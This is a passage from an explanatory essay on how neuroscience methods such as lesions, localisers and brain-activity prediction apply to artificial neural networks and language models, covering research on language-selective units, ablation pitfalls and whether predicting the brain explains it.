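Hanna and colleagues note that researchers studying mechanisms in the human brain rely on natural experiments such as brain damage, or on transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disturbs a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses. Optogenetics, which uses light to control chosen neurons, is limited to animals.

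| | Artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Every weight, exactly | Partial maps in large brains, with little information about what each synapse does |
| Activity | Every unit, for any input | A sample of cells, or voxels that pool many cells |
| Intervention | Any activation, set to any value | Damage or magnetic pulses in people, finer control in animals |
| Replay | Same input and same starting state | Same input, but the brain's state has changed |

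Better wiring maps will help, but biologists have had a map of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and, as He and colleagues point out, the map alone did not explain the worm's behaviour. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, a result the researchers call biologically meaningless because worms have no legs. The trained network evidently compensated for the wrong wiring, so realistic behaviour is weak evidence that the wiring in such a model works as it does in the animal.

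Even with full access to a network, researchers can misjudge a unit's role when they disable it. They often set its activation to zero, which may be a value it never takes. Suppose a unit's activation is about 50 for every input. It carries almost no information, but later layers are tuned to a value near 50, so a zero could disrupt them badly and make the unit look important. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this mistake here. Hanna and colleagues warn that averages can also produce unusual combinations of activity, so they prefer patching in values from another real input.

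### Which physical differences matter

Researchers were leaving out biological detail long before today's AI networks existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Whether a comparison of brain cells and network units can leave out other biological details depends on the claim it is meant to support.

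He et al. recommend neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which they explain using a cash register. At the *computational* level, the register adds prices. At the *algorithmic* level, it represents the prices in a form such as decimal digits and follows steps such as adding the last digits first and carrying when needed. At the *implementation* level, gears or silicon circuits carry out those steps. A mechanical register and an electronic one could use the same algorithm with no physical parts in common. Two electronic registers could also use different algorithms, perhaps one decimal and one binary.

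A person and a language model both continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", which agrees with the subject, "keys". This is a match at the computational level. To match at the algorithmic level, they would have to represent whether the subject is singular or plural in a comparable way and use that information in comparable steps. Physical differences matter at this level only if they change the steps or what the system represents.

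| Difference | Can usually be set aside if | Matters if |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes and timing | A cell's average rate carries the information | The order of spikes carries information, or tuning changes during the response |
| Cell types | The claim concerns what a group of cells computes | The claim matches one neuron to one artificial unit |
| Feedback | The early response is enough for the task | Later areas change the response of earlier ones |
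| Chemical signalling | The animal's state stays the same | Alertness or reward changes what the circuit does |
| Continued learning | The experiment is short | The brain adapts to damage or to repeated stimuli |

The timing of responses rules out some simple comparisons between brain cells and network units. For example, the face cells that Shi and colleagues recorded reversed their tuning over time. A network with feedback might reproduce this reversal, but an ordinary image classifier can't, because it passes each picture through its layers only once.

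The brain may need two cells to do what one artificial neuron does, because most cortical neurons either excite or inhibit the cells they connect to, while an artificial neuron can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. If the brain and the network used the same algorithm in this way, a search for one-to-one matches between their units would miss it.

Learning is a particular problem for lesion studies because, as Jonas and Kording note, other brain regions may take over from a damaged one. A patient tested months after a stroke has had time to adapt, while a damaged language model with fixed weights can't relearn. The two may therefore do badly on the same test without having lost the same thing.

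The body is harder to fit into the table. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes what the brain does, since everything the brain senses or does passes through the body. The body also matters at Marr's computational level, because a brain that controls legs solves a different problem from a classifier that sorts photographs.

### Finding language units and switching them off

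Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a *localiser*, a scan that compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They treated each number in a layer's output as a unit and selected the 1% of units whose responses to sentences most clearly exceeded their responses to non-words, which is about 1,300 units in a model with 131,072.

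On new stimuli, the selected units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words, as the brain's language areas do. They also predicted activity in people's language areas better than randomly chosen units did, mainly when the regression could use only a small share of the model's units.

The researchers then disabled the language units in ten models. With these units off, the model Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" with strings of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were off. Disabling as little as 0.125% of units lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

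So the units are selective for language, and the models need them for it. This is stronger evidence than selectivity alone, but it doesn't establish what the units do. They could be more like the 1,560 transistors that every game needed than like a specialised language system. The random units might also be a poor control if they usually have smaller activations, since switching them off would then disturb the model less.

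People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs. A text model is harder to test because it has to read the problem and give its answer in language. AlKhamissi told EPFL, the Swiss university where the work took place, that a better comparison would be to disable the language units in a model that also processes images and check whether it can still identify objects.

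The localiser has been less successful with other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for thinking about other minds in four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues followed this up with two localisers, tested in 11 language models and five that also process images, in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). One compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and the other compared hard sums with easy ones.

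Disabling the units with the strongest responses did not lower scores significantly more than disabling random units. On one mathematics test, disabling the least active units lowered scores the most. Disabling units from the mathematics localiser also lowered scores on the false-belief tests more than disabling units from the false-belief localiser. There were only ten stories of each kind, so a larger set might work better. Still, these results are a reason not to infer a unit's function from a difference in its responses.

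Hanna and colleagues applied the stricter circuit test to five models and ten tasks. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and half concerned its use, such as recalling facts or reasoning. The circuits for the form tasks shared few components, which is evidence against a single network for linguistic form. Yet a circuit for one form task performed the other form tasks better than it performed the use tasks, so these circuits may have something in common that counting shared components misses. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports more sharing within the narrower category of grammatical agreement.

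The way a researcher ranks units by importance can also change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to English and Chinese in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. The measure of importance affected which language appeared to have its own units and how cleanly those units separated the two languages.

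A lesioned model can resemble patients for reasons unrelated to which units were disturbed. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared damaged models with people who had lost language abilities. Across the patients as a group, disturbing random units matched the data as well as disturbing units found with a localiser. The overall match therefore can't show which units correspond to the damaged brain areas, though finer comparisons of individual patients might still favour the localised units.

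### Damaging the model to test its match with the brain

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a model are needed to predict brain activity. They used six models and fMRI data from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes. They trained the models further on each language, estimated each weight's importance from its size and gradient, and separated weights that mattered for all three languages from those that mattered mainly for one.

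Setting the top 1% of the shared weights to zero lowered the average correlation with brain activity by 60%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the match depends on a compact core. However, zeroing these weights also almost destroyed the models' ability to process language. In Qwen2.5-7B, *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among all of this model's tokens would have given a perplexity of only about 150,000.

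A model in that state would probably lose most kinds of information about the text, so we can't tell from the 60% drop which kind the brain shares. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They included a control that removed randomly chosen weights, and they suggest comparing lesions that harm language ability equally. About 40% of the correlation survived, and something very simple, such as the timing of the words, could account for part of it.

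The models still worked after the weights specific to a single language were removed. Removing English-specific weights reduced prediction accuracy most for English speakers, and each of the other languages showed the same pattern for its own speakers. Cui and colleagues interpret this as evidence for language-specific specialisations within a mostly shared system.

This is persuasive evidence about the models but not about the brain. The English speakers heard English, so the researchers predicted their responses from the model's processing of English text. A model that processes English badly will predict those responses badly, even if English and Chinese speakers' brains work the same way. Where prediction worsens could be more informative, and Cui and colleagues found scattered patches more sensitive to one language's lesion. To attribute these patches to the brain, they would need to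 show that differences between the recordings don't explain them.

A narrower lesion can give a clearer answer. Mariya Toneva's group wanted to know why models trained only on text predict activity in auditory cortex, as Yang and colleagues also found. When the group located and disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict that activity. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) explains that words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds. The model represented the length of the written word while the cortex responded to its sounds, so the good prediction did not reflect a shared mechanism.

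### Does predicting the brain explain it?

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that predicting a system accurately doesn't amount to understanding it. Ptolemy's system of circles within circles predicted the positions of the planets accurately but was wrong about how they move. They also cite neural networks trained on orbits simulated entirely with Newton's laws, which predicted the orbits well but failed at related physics problems.

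Their closest example from brain science is Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics found that it sometimes predicted the choices accurately without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in earlier choices. People can't do a task without that information. Pavlick summed up the objection as "You can't explain one black box with another black box" in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*.

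These examples are strong evidence that success on one kind of prediction isn't enough. But researchers found the failures mostly by testing further predictions. The orbit networks failed on new physics problems, and Centaur's flaw became apparent when it did well with the instructions removed. A model that also predicted what happens when researchers stimulate or silence particular neurons would be much harder to dismiss, though *The digital sphinx* shows that a flexible enough model can produce the right behaviour from the wrong parts.

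Serre and Pavlick expect predictive models to be useful in medicine, and they think interpretability could make them a source of hypotheses about the brain. For example, researchers can make a language model produce the opposite of a word by adding a fixed "antonym" direction to its activity. If human concepts are organised similarly, the brain's responses to "good" and "bad" should differ in the same way as its responses to "hot" and "cold". Brain recordings could show this prediction to be false.

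The question has become more urgent as spending has grown. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on models trained on large amounts of brain data. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will help explain how brains work, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

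Brunton's worm-and-fly model included a body and moved realistically, yet it explained neither animal. Including a body therefore helps only if the connections between it and the nervous system are realistic too. However, researchers have already used digital twins to form hypotheses they might not have reached alone, such as Karantzas and colleagues' account of what suppresses V4 neurons. This supports using predictive models to make discoveries, even if the model itself is not the explanation.

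Size is another obstacle, because a model could have the right mechanism and still leave neuroscientists with millions of weights to interpret. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* asks whether anyone could compress such a model into ideas that are easy to think with, like Newton's laws, which explain why a person on a swivel chair spins faster with their arms pulled in.

Toneva proposes treating AI models as "model organisms", complex systems that researchers did not design to test a theory and must study through experiments. When a model is too unlike the brain, Toneva's group trains it further on brain recordings, a method called *brain-tuning*. The tuned models better predict brain responses for new people and stories. This makes them more useful for generating hypotheses, but their similarity to the brain is no longer independent evidence that the two systems arrived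 at the same solution.

The Transmitter's *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (2026) objects that applying the term to language models ignores the explanatory power of shared evolutionary history and could distort funding priorities. The point about evolution is a good one. A mechanism in a mouse has some chance of existing in people because the two species inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, and language models don't share that ancestry. Toneva's proposal can meet this objection if researchers treat what they find in a model as a hypothesis and test it separately in the brain.

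### Writing down a mechanism

A shared vocabulary of responses needs terms for stimuli, such as "curved edge" or "place name". A vocabulary of mechanisms would also need terms for operations, such as *compare*, *store* or *suppress*, and a way to specify where inputs come from and where the output goes. Each entry would have to include the level of the claim and the conditions under which it holds. It should also include a prediction of what an intervention would do, since the results of interventions distinguished the detector, the relay and the spur.

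For a unit in a language model, a response entry might read "more active after a plural subject". A mechanism entry could make three claims, each of which researchers could check: the unit stores whether the subject is singular or plural until the verb, it receives this information from units that respond to plural nouns, and replacing its activation with one from a singular sentence changes the model's output from "are" to "is".

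Suppose a transformer unit and a group of neurons in a person are both more active after a plural subject, such as "keys". Their response descriptions would match, but the model and the person might choose the verb in different ways. A transformer keeps its activations for every earlier word, so it could look back at "keys" when it reaches the verb. A listener can't hear the word again and has to hold something in memory. The model's unit might therefore record the subject's number without the model using that record to choose the verb.

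Patching would settle the question in the model. If the choice of verb depends on the stored number, changing that number just before the verb should change the choice. If the model instead looks back at "keys", the change should have no effect. In a person, researchers would need less direct tests. Kriegeskorte Lab's *Making Models Disagree to Learn How Brains Compute* describes choosing tests by looking for stimuli on which rival models make different predictions. For instance, a long phrase full of singular nouns between "keys" and "are" might disrupt a stored number more than it disrupts a search for the subject. Until someone runs such a test, the entry for the neurons should describe only what they respond to.
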